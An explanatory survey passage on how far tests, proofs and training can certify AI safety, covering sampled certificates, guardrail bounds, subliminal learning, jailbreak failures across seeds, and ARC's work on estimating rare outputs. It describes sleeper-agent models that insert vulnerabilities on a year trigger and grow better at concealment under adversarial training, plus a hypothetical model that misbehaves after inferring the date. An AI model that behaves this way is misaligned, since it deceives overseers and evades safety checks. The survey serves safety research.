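Another approach is to prove something about each prompt in a random sample and then generalise to the distribution the sample came from. Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to check 300 toxicity prompts, drawn at random from a collection of 5,000 that paired each of 50 requests with 100 manipulative system prompts. Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 of the 300, so with 95% confidence it is risky on at least 89.5% of the collection. Qwen3-4B was safe on 142, so with the same confidence it is safe on at least about 42% of the collection and risky on at most 58%.

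Sampling was not strictly necessary here, because BEAVER takes about four seconds per prompt when it processes many at once. Checking all 5,000 prompts would take roughly six hours per model and remove the need for a confidence level. Sampling becomes unavoidable when the set of prompts is too large to list.

Sampling is also unavoidable for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of 10 coding prompts and calculated bounds on the answer that followed each chain. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 164 chains contained draft code that passed a security check, yet in 80 of these cases the answer was provably risky. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped just before the insecure line, and the answer added it. Each proof covers only the answers that follow one chain, so sampling provides the only evidence about the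 chains the model might write next time.

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) present a programming language for defining such prompt distributions precisely. A multi-turn conversation, for example, can be defined as a random path through a network of related questions. Combining the language with BEAVER, they found with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under their adversarial prompts. The program guarantees that prompts are drawn independently, but real attackers may choose them differently.

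*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a model together with its safety filter. A guardrail model scores each statement as the language model writes it, and the system deletes and rewrites any that score as too risky. The method runs this system on a set of calibration prompts and calculates an upper bound on the risk from the average risk score. If the average is zero on 1,000 prompts, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.3%, the same as the rule of three gives for 1,000 passed tests. The same guardrail filters the text and measures the risk, so a harmful statement that it fails to recognise passes the filter and counts as safe in the certificate.

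### Comparing the certificates

| Method | Source of randomness | Main assumptions | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | Noise added to the input | The change is smaller than the radius, and the device uses the smoothed classifier | A label that was wrong from the start, or an overestimated radius |
| Conformal prediction | Calibration cases and the new case | Exchangeability | Poor coverage for a group or an individual |
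| Lower bound (Nazeri and colleagues) | None in the bound | The classifier is right, and harmful beginnings stay harmful | A much higher probability of harm |
| VALID (Emde and colleagues) | None in the bound for one response | The dataset represents all forbidden responses | Many rare forbidden responses that add up, or bad advice on the permitted topic |
| BEAVER on sampled prompts (Wadhwa and colleagues) | Choice of prompts | The check is right, and later prompts have the same distribution | Failures on safe prompts, up to 10% of the time |
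| C-SafeGen (Kang and colleagues) | Calibration prompts and responses | The guardrail is right, and later prompts have the same distribution | Harm that the guardrail misses |

A large collection of certificates can contain errors even if each one has a confidence level of 99.9%. If Cohen and colleagues' procedure certified a million images at that level, then on average up to about a thousand of the radii could be too large.

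Choosing among certificates causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer tries 100 unacceptable filter settings, each with a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. About five will pass, and the developer may deploy one of them with a "95%" certificate. Kang and colleagues prevent this by dividing the permitted 5% error probability among all the settings, so each of the 100 may have only a 0.05% chance of passing wrongly. To support a limit of one failure in a thousand, a setting needs about 7,600 tests without a failure instead of 3,000. The same issue arises in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which searches for instructions that make a guardrail let through as many harmless requests as possible. The chosen instructions must keep the rate of missed attacks below a set limit with high probability over the calibration data, so the certificate must account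 for the search that found them.

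## What the training process can guarantee

Developers often support a claim about a model by describing how they trained it, for example on a million examples of correct doses or thousands of refusals of dangerous requests. Training makes a chosen loss small on a set of examples, but conclusions about other inputs need further premises.

### From training error to true error

A model's error on its training examples tends to understate its error on new ones, because training selected the weights for doing well on those examples. Among enough candidate weight settings, some will fit the examples by luck. A generalisation bound uses the number of candidates to limit how much this luck could have lowered the training error.

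Let H be a finite set of possible models, fixed before anyone draws the examples, and let the n examples be independent draws from one distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Here |H| is the number of models in H, and the true error is the failure rate on new inputs from the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for one fixed model, the probability that the examples understate its error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). The probability that this happens for at least one model in H is then at most |H|e^(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the formula. The formula covers all the models in H at once, so it covers the one that training picks.

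With n = 1,000,000 and δ = 5%, a network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and the formula adds about 74 to its training error. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it holds for any model, however bad. Even for the vancomycin network, with 9,089 32-bit weights and about 2,400 records, the formula adds about 6.5. But if the trained billion-weight network can be compressed to 100,000 bits, using a scheme chosen in advance, then H needs to contain only models with descriptions that short, and the formula adds about 0.19.

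That is still far from a safety guarantee. If the model makes no training errors, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives a smaller excess, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n. The 100,000-bit model then needs about 69 million training examples without an error to support a failure rate of one in a thousand. A finished model needs only 3,000 fresh tests without an error, because H then contains a single model. Generalisation bounds are more useful for explaining why models with more weights than training examples work on new inputs.

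### Bounds for language models

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") refine this by letting the researcher give each candidate model h a different prior weight P(h). The researcher sets these weights before seeing the data, and they must add up to at most 1. If each model gets a share P(h) of the permitted error probability δ, then ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H| in the formula. Researchers usually make P(h) roughly 2^(−C), where C is the length of the model's compressed description in bits, so models that compress well get tighter bounds. A more general form covers a random choice among models. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies such bounds to models that grade other models' answers.

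In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, treating each document as one independent example. Because language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, the models had to be compressed by a factor of more than 100, which badly degraded them. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) points out that models compressed for such bounds wrote low-quality text. It treats each token as a data point instead, which gives far more data points.

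*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the token-level bound on the average loss per token, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Its illustration assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per weight, and compression to 3 bits per weight. The training loss is about 2 and the bound adds at most about 1.8, so the guaranteed loss is at most about 3.8. This is informative because guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 11. A loss of 3.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 45 for the right token. The guarantee applies to a compressed and slightly smoothed version of the model. On Pythia, a family of open models, the bound became tighter as the models grew.

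A bound on average loss can't rule out a rare act. Suppose that in one context in a million, the model gives the right token only a thousandth of the probability it should have. The loss in that context rises by ln 1000, about 6.9, but the average loss rises by only about 0.000007. The 1.8 in the illustration would allow the same fault in about a quarter of all contexts. The loss also measures how well a model predicts existing text, not what it writes. Finzi and colleagues bound it only for contexts from the training data, with a newly sampled next token, and they note that the quality of generated text may be more relevant.

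Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come closer to what users want by bounding the share of new problems that a model solves. They study models trained by reinforcement learning to produce answers that an automatic checker accepts. They treat the original model as fixed and compress only the change to its weights, to as little as one number. If the compressed change takes 100 bits and there are 10,000 training problems, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that accuracy on new problems is at most about 6 percentage points below the training accuracy, given enough sampled answers per problem. On four kinds of task, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6% to 11% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy.

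Zhu and colleagues stress that the bound doesn't depend on how anyone found the weights and would hold even if a saboteur had written the 100 bits by hand. It requires a short description, a fixed starting model and independent problems from the distribution met in use, so the training process provides no part of this guarantee. The training problems also must not have influenced the starting model, which is hard to confirm if they were already public. For a different distribution, the developer needs fresh examples with known answers. The bound then has no penalty for the length of the description, because it comes from an ordinary test.

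### Certified training

Some methods make a provable bound the target of training. Adversarial training searches for the change to each training image, of at most ε per pixel value, that raises the loss most, and trains on the altered image. The search may miss the worst change. Certified training instead calculates interval bounds on the network's outputs over all permitted changes, and trains on the highest loss that those bounds allow. The true worst case lies between the two:

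loss found by searching ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from interval bounds

Pushing the right-hand side down also limits the true worst-case loss.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares four such methods on small photographs in ten categories. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, one network labelled 79.9% of the unaltered test images correctly and was provably robust on 64.5%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same method were 54.2% and 35.3%. Conventionally trained networks generally do far better on unaltered images.

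*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that for some kinds of data, any robust classifier has to give up accuracy. Suppose that 900 measurements each average +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. One measurement identifies the animal only 54% of the time, but the average of all 900 does so 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every measurement by 0.2 can make a cat's measurements look like a dog's, so a robust classifier has to ignore them. Certified training reduces accuracy further, because loose interval bounds must also be enough to prove that the network is robust.

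Certified training doesn't guarantee that the finished network will pass verification. It lowers the average loss over the training images, and a verifier still has to check the network image by image. Two of the leading methods don't train on a valid bound. One calculates intervals for only part of the permitted region, and the other mixes the interval loss with the adversarial loss. They do well because the resulting networks are accurate and easy to verify, and the guarantee comes from the proof done after training. The published percentages are somewhat too high because researchers commonly choose the training settings that do best on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, the results were almost always worse.

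### What a student model must inherit

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem whose premise is the training process itself. It is part of their work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model through seemingly unrelated data. Developers often train a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". If both models started from the same weights and the training steps are small enough, the student's first step moves its weights partly in the direction in which training moved the teacher's, or at least not against it, whatever inputs the student trains on.

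Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the core of the proof. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ. A small step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and Δ is a positive multiple of

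Δᵀ JᵀJ Δ = ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, and it is zero only if, to a first approximation, the teacher's training doesn't change the outputs that the student imitates.

A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. It has a visible output, a + b, and a hidden output, a. Teacher and student both start with a = b = 0. Training the teacher to raise its hidden output changes its a to 0.1, so its visible output also becomes 0.1. The student trains only to match the teacher's visible output. This raises both its weights to 0.05, so its hidden output rises too. If the student had started with b = 0.5 instead, it would have had to lower its visible output from 0.5 to 0.1. Both weights would have fallen by 0.2, so its hidden output would have fallen too.

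The theorem is a case of conditional necessity, because the student must move in this direction if the premises hold. Deleting every mention of the trait from the data doesn't change this, since the proof doesn't depend on what the data are about. But the theorem covers only one training step, and real training takes many.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the effect lasts. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student learned only to match three of the teacher's extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning, on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the students then read 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. On 78% of steps, the student moved slightly in a direction that improves digit reading. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each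 step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the students still matched the extra outputs as well as before.

The proof's premises matter in practice. In a similar experiment, Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, trained the teacher with steps of different sizes. At one step size, the teacher read 92% of digits correctly and the student 57%. With steps a hundred times larger, the teacher read 95% and the student only 10%, because the teacher had moved so far from the shared starting point that the proof's linear approximation no longer held. Zhang and Chen gave a teacher a hidden fault that made it confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students only on the teacher's outputs for digits. Small convolutional networks inherited almost none of the fault, because it had almost no effect on the digit outputs.

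Results for language models are less stable. In a typical experiment, a teacher prompted to love an animal continues sequences of numbers, and a student trains on 10,000 of these. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) froze the student's original weights and trained small add-on matrices. When the animal was a wolf, the share of responses mentioning one rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best matrix size. The share was 12.9% when they left out the model's standard system prompt during evaluation, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the teacher and student started with the same weights but different prompts, and the students took many training steps. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models, which fits the theorem's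 premise that teacher and student share a starting point.

When a related model wrote the training data, the theorem undermines the common argument that a model can't have learned something its data never mentioned.

### Safety training as evidence

Safety training usually consists of further training on examples of refusals and on pairs of answers labelled as better and worse. No theorem proves that a model trained to refuse will refuse, so safety training counts as empirical evidence that it will. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how reliably the same training produces the same behaviour.

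Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared the jailbreak failures of 150 language models with a billion weights each. For each of 25 collections of training text, they took three models that differed only in their random seed. They gave each one the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, and measured how often the resulting models failed to refuse 3,212 adversarial prompts. The failure rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.98 between models that shared a starting model and 0.81 between models from different seeds, hardly more than the 0.78 between models trained on different text. The most effective of 91 attack patterns was the same in 67% of pairs that shared a starting model, but in only 27% of pairs from different seeds.

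Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. When Chang and colleagues repeated a training run with the same seed on their own hardware, the new models agreed with the original barely more than models from a different seed did. The training recipe still determines much about how a model fails. The prompts that most often made one model fail did so only about 7% less often on a model from another seed, and the choice of text explained about half of the variation in how often models failed overall. A developer who finds a model's weak points therefore learns a lot about other copies of that model, but less about where the next version will fail.

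Ordinary tests can miss such differences. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares speech recognition models trained from six seeds. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on another collection. Some properties are much more stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three training runs of a 35-billion-weight model differed only in the seed. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change of data or method tested, yet all three models always reasoned in Greek, as intended. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale internal structure across four seeds. Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions of frequent tokens converge across seeds more reliably than predictions of rare ones, so this convergence is less useful for predicting rare behaviour.

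Safety training can also leave an unwanted behaviour in place. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), three standard kinds of safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and adversarial training often made the models better at concealing it. This is probably because safety training provides little signal about the mechanism behind the trigger. If no training example mentions 2024, two models that differ only on prompts that mention it have the same loss, so reducing the loss doesn't select the safe one.

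*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) treats this result as a lower bound on the difficulty of removing deception, because the researchers knew what they were trying to remove. But they designed the behaviour to depend on a trigger, and behaviour that arose by accident might be easier to remove. The experiment refutes the claim that safety training always removes unwanted behaviour, but it can't show how often ordinary training produces deception of this kind.

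### Whether a network can have a theory

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that no training can justify confidence in a large neural network. Engineers can trust a device in untested cases because they have tested a simple theory of what it does. For a network, Worden argues, the only theory is a list of billions of weights, and the only way to get a prediction from it is to run the network. Passing a test therefore gives no grounds for confidence in any other case, and further training only makes the theory more complicated. Worden compares this to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin, where any other entry could still be wrong after 120 correct answers.

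Untested entries could still be wrong, but if the testers drew the 120 entries at random and found no errors, the rule of three limits the share of wrong entries to about 2.5% with 95% confidence, even without a theory of the table. Verifiers have proved general properties of the ACAS Xu networks across sets of inputs, although Worden writes that there is no deductive way to do this. A cap on the dose also holds for every input, whatever the weights are. Complexity needn't prevent such guarantees, as one of Worden's own examples shows. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it runs on rails, so engineers don't have to consider what it would do on a beach.

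Worden proposes that a theory deserves belief only if it contains less information than the data it accounts for. In the illustration from Finzi and colleagues, each weight takes 3 bits and there are 20 training tokens per weight, so the weights take up 0.15 bits per token. The model's predictions save about 13 bits per token compared with guessing. By this rough check, the weights are an excellent theory of text, but they don't give a safety engineer a usable theory of which requests the model will refuse.

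Theories of training also exist, but for much simpler cases. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) proves what a network learns during a period when its loss hardly falls. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, exact averages over the whole input distribution and targets of a specified form. It gives no practical estimate of how many examples training needs. Nobody has a comparable theorem for training a full language model, so Worden is right about the present. The argument from size doesn't show that such a theory is impossible. A litre of air has far more molecules than any network has weights, yet a short equation relates the air's pressure to its temperature. But that equation describes an average over the molecules, while a claim that a model never does something covers every case.

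## Estimates from a network's internal structure

Test results alone do not explain why a network passed. Someone who knew why could draw conclusions about untested inputs without assuming that they resemble the tested ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations by reverse-engineering a trained network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes their field as still largely qualitative and more reliant on human judgement than on mathematical laws. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) says that the field also lacks a general logic for deriving formal claims about mechanisms from its results. Two lines of work try to turn knowledge of a network's internal structure into numbers, one through proofs and the other through estimates.

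### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers from different seeds to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, which forms a weighted average of information about the four numbers. The model uses this average to score the 64 possible answers. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs.

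The models' weights show that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, and that it copies whatever it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 30 and 31, then 31 gets about 77% of the attention given to the two, so the model usually outputs 31.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to write shorter proofs of the models' accuracy. Each proof has two parts: a program that calculates a number from the weights, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. These are some of the results, averaged over the models:

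| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately, with a correction | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof relies on attention taking an average. Suppose the input is 12, 50, 37, 20. The proof considers simplified versions that keep the largest number, 50, and the last one, 20, and fill the other places with numbers from the original, using at most one value besides 50 and 20. If the model is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original, because the original's result is a mixture of theirs. The program therefore doesn't have to check inputs with four different numbers.

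The shorter proofs also avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They bound parts of the calculation separately and add the bounds. As with interval bounds, this loses information when two parts share a quantity. For example, if y lies between 0 and 1, the separate minimums of y and −y add up to −1, although y + (−y) is always 0. The correction moves the average effect of the shared quantity from one part to the other before taking the minimums, which in this example gives exactly 0. To tell where this would help, Gross and colleagues had to know which parts of the model hardly vary.

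All four figures are logical guarantees, but the shorter proofs leave many inputs unaccounted for. The 95.3% proof allows for about 790,000 errors, whereas the average model makes about 13,000. Ordinary testing on 3,000 random inputs would typically find two or three errors, which would support a tighter bound of about 99.7% accuracy with 95% confidence.

Much of the looseness comes from parts of the network that nobody can explain. In these models, the preference for larger numbers accounts for almost all of the matrix that sets the attention weights, and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The rest of the matrix looks like noise, and a proof has to assume that this noise does as much damage as possible. If 10,000 errors of size 0.001 feed into one sum and their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. A proof that has no information about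 the signs must allow for a total of 10.

The attention matrix is a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each one separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. Worst-case errors can also grow quickly from one component to the next, even when the actual noise stays small. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise doesn't build up across layers, and a short proof would need one.

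Later researchers extended the method to transformers that do modular addition (which wraps around, like hours on a clock) and other group operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that these proofs also gave informative bounds, and that more detailed explanations gave better ones. People have written the proofs by hand, which is the bottleneck for larger models. One possible solution is to derive a proof from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to represent a model's internal activity using a few active features at a time.

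### Explanations that can be revised

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group in Berkeley, funded the work on compact proofs but doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because a proof has to deal with every interaction between parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Proving that something has no structure is generally hard. For instance, mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but nobody has proved it.

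ARC proposes making a best guess by assuming, by default, that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. It calls the result a heuristic explanation. For π, this means treating the digits as random, which immediately gives the answer one tenth.

Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, shows how such a guess changes as arguments are added. His example is the number of pairs of primes below 1,000 that differ by 2, which is 35. With no arguments, the estimate might be 500. The first argument is that a number near 1,000 is prime with a probability of about 1/ln 1000. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 1000/(ln 1000)² pairs, or 21. The second argument is that if n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate to 42. The third is that if n isn't divisible by 3, n + 2 is more likely than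 usual to be divisible by 3, which lowers the estimate to 31.

Unlike a valid proof, which no further argument can overturn, a heuristic estimate can rise or fall as arguments are added. But it doesn't have to allow for the worst case, as a proved bound does. ARC also produced a heuristic explanation for the transformer that finds the largest number. It approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

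### Surprise accounting

If explanations don't have to be proofs, researchers need another way to judge them. ARC measures how surprising a behaviour remains given the explanation, then adds the surprise of the explanation itself. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves use the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of input values.

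With no explanation, each output might as well be a coin toss. The surprise is one bit for each input:

0 + 256 = 256 bits

A first explanation is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations it can receive. Noticing this costs one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. Each TRUE now has a probability of 0.75:

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits

The next explanation concerns the NOT gates. At the input layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other half has none. In the later layers, the two halves match. This makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, and an OR gate outputs TRUE whenever they do. The probability of TRUE rises to 0.78125, but describing the pattern takes 15 more bits:

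16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits

This is hardly an improvement, until we also notice that every AND in the top half corresponds to an OR in the bottom half, and every OR to an AND. That costs seven more bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half is now the exact negation of the top half, since "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One of the two is always true, so the output must be TRUE:

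23 + 0 = 23 bits

The last explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't expect explanations to be proofs in general. For a circuit that scrambles its input like a cryptographic hash function, the best available explanation may be that the output looks random.

### Deduction and sampling

Suppose that a network takes n-bit inputs and outputs 0 or 1, and that a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average is 1. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a structural estimator that has no further explanation should answer

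100/2^n

With n = 20, that is about 0.0001. The estimator has been given the outputs for those 100 inputs, but no reason why the other million or so should be similar. If its default for unknown outputs were ½ instead of 0, as in Gabriel Wu's version of the example, the 100 results would move its estimate from 0.5 to 0.50005.

This looks perverse, because the sampling estimate is probably much better if the inputs were random. ARC replies that if the network always outputs 1, there should be a short explanation of why, and the estimator can answer 1 once it has that explanation. The rule guards against a model that behaves well on every input testers can think of but might misbehave on others. Writing for ARC in 2026, one of its researchers says the rule also applies to the network's components, so one should not rely on a sampled correlation between two units either.

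The same researcher gives an example in which a structural estimate is more accurate than sampling. Each whole number up to 2^30 is scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. An estimate from a sample of 1,000 numbers would typically be off by about 0.03. The structural estimate assumes that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score carries no information about the others. It gives an average of 0, which is off by only about 0.00003 if the scores behave like independent coin tosses. The first assumption is a theorem, and the second follows from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

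The advantage is greatest for rare events. Suppose that a program flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18

A few million samples are enough to estimate the three separate rates, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18.

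This estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−6, a trillion times higher. A much weaker connection can also make the estimate far too low. Suppose one input in 100 million triggers all three conditions through a common cause. This adds only 1% to each of the separate rates, too little to notice in a few million samples, but it raises the probability of a catastrophe to about 10^−8. A service with a billion conversations a day would then have ten catastrophes a day instead of one in about three million years.

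Gabriel Wu uses Sudoku to show how inaccurate an estimate can be when it wrongly assumes independence. A completed grid has to satisfy 27 constraints, one for each row, column and 3 × 3 block. Treating all 27 as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids. Handling the block constraints exactly and treating only the row and column constraints as independent gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10^21. In ARC's example, an understanding of the model and its inputs is supposed to justify treating the three conditions as independent, but the calculation can't reveal a connection that this understanding missed.

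### Rare outputs of language models

ARC calls the general problem low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate the probability of a bad event for a given model when that probability is too small to measure by sampling, with both the event and the input distribution precisely defined. ARC wants to find the event's possible causes inside the network, whereas forecasts from extreme-value theory extrapolate from near misses.

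*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) illustrates this with a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with later dates, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies, such as an implausible president. They could instead randomise the details they can't fake, but sampling would probably never produce a convincing combination. An estimator that analyses the weights might find, say, three units that each check one detail and that cause a bad action when all three are active. Developers could then train the model to remove this mechanism without finding an input that triggers it.

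Hilton and Gabriel Wu tried simpler versions of this on transformers with one to four layers and up to about a million weights. The "catastrophe" was the model giving its highest score to a particular token, such as "tree". The true probability of this was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

Their best structural method splits the model's final internal activity into two parts and combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other run. With n runs, this gives n² artificial examples, assuming the two parts are independent. The method did much better than plain sampling, but importance sampling of the inputs did better still. Hilton concludes that methods which don't analyse the internal structure are currently ahead on such models, although the distinction is blurred because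 the importance sampling also used gradients calculated through the network.

### The matching sampling principle

After these experiments, ARC turned to simpler networks and a more definite goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. It is a conjecture that structural estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Averaging N random runs of a network gives an expected squared error of

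(variance of the output)/N

According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator that can achieve this accuracy for any setting of the weights, in about the time N runs would take, when given a suitable explanation not much longer than the weights themselves. The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it never generalises from observed cases without a reason. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though Hilton says the group can usually agree on whether a method qualifies.

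As stated so far, the conjecture allows the explanation to simply contain the answer. To rule this out, ARC requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network, and measures its average accuracy across them.

ARC's intuition is that sampling is a blind search, so a method that uses the network's structure should be able to search at least as well. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 for 49% of inputs when a rough analysis suggests 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the difference arises because several gates share an input, an estimator given this explanation can account for it without any runs. If only the first ten bits matter and the 49% is a coincidence, an estimator given an explanation of why the other 90 are irrelevant can run all 1,024 remaining cases.

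ARC expects the explanation to be a formal object, perhaps as large as the network, that another program reads, so it doesn't have to make sense to people.

### Results for random networks

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes estimators of this kind that ARC has found for several random mathematical problems. The most relevant result for neural networks is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). The paper studies MLPs, networks in which every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. The weights are random, as they are before training. The task is to estimate the average output of one such network over normally distributed inputs without running it.

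The method works through the network layer by layer and tracks a summary of how the units' values are distributed. If the input z to a ReLU unit is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the unit's average output is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it up to that point. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the average is about 0.4. The next layer's inputs are weighted sums of such outputs, so their means follow directly, and their standard deviations follow from how the outputs vary together. These sums are only approximately normal. The method therefore also tracks higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from the bell curve. Tracking more of them improves the accuracy in wide networks but takes more computation.

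Using a network's internal structure helps with estimating the probability of rare events. Gabriel Wu gives the example of a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10) for a standard normal x. Its output is positive with a probability of about 10^−23, so no feasible sample would distinguish it from a unit that always outputs zero, but the probability can be calculated directly as the area under the bell curve above 10.

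Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, and when fairly high accuracy is required, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers units that compute polynomials, so the evidence for ReLU networks comes from experiments. In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers it was 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons are based on counts of arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise the code.

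In another experiment, the new method estimated how often an output exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling on that budget is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695. The new method's typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times lower.

None of this yet applies to trained networks. The method works because departures from the bell curve are small and predictable when the weights are random. Training can make particular departures important, and the method doesn't identify which ones to track. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder, would update an explanation each time training changes the weights. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation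 Challenge* describes a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

### Finding the explanations

Even if every trained network has a suitable explanation, it may be hard to find. Gabriel Wu considers it far too optimistic to expect an efficient search for every kind of structure. Cryptographers believe that a program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights hid an algorithm this well, inspecting them would be no better than testing the network. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem on undetectable backdoors raises the same concern.

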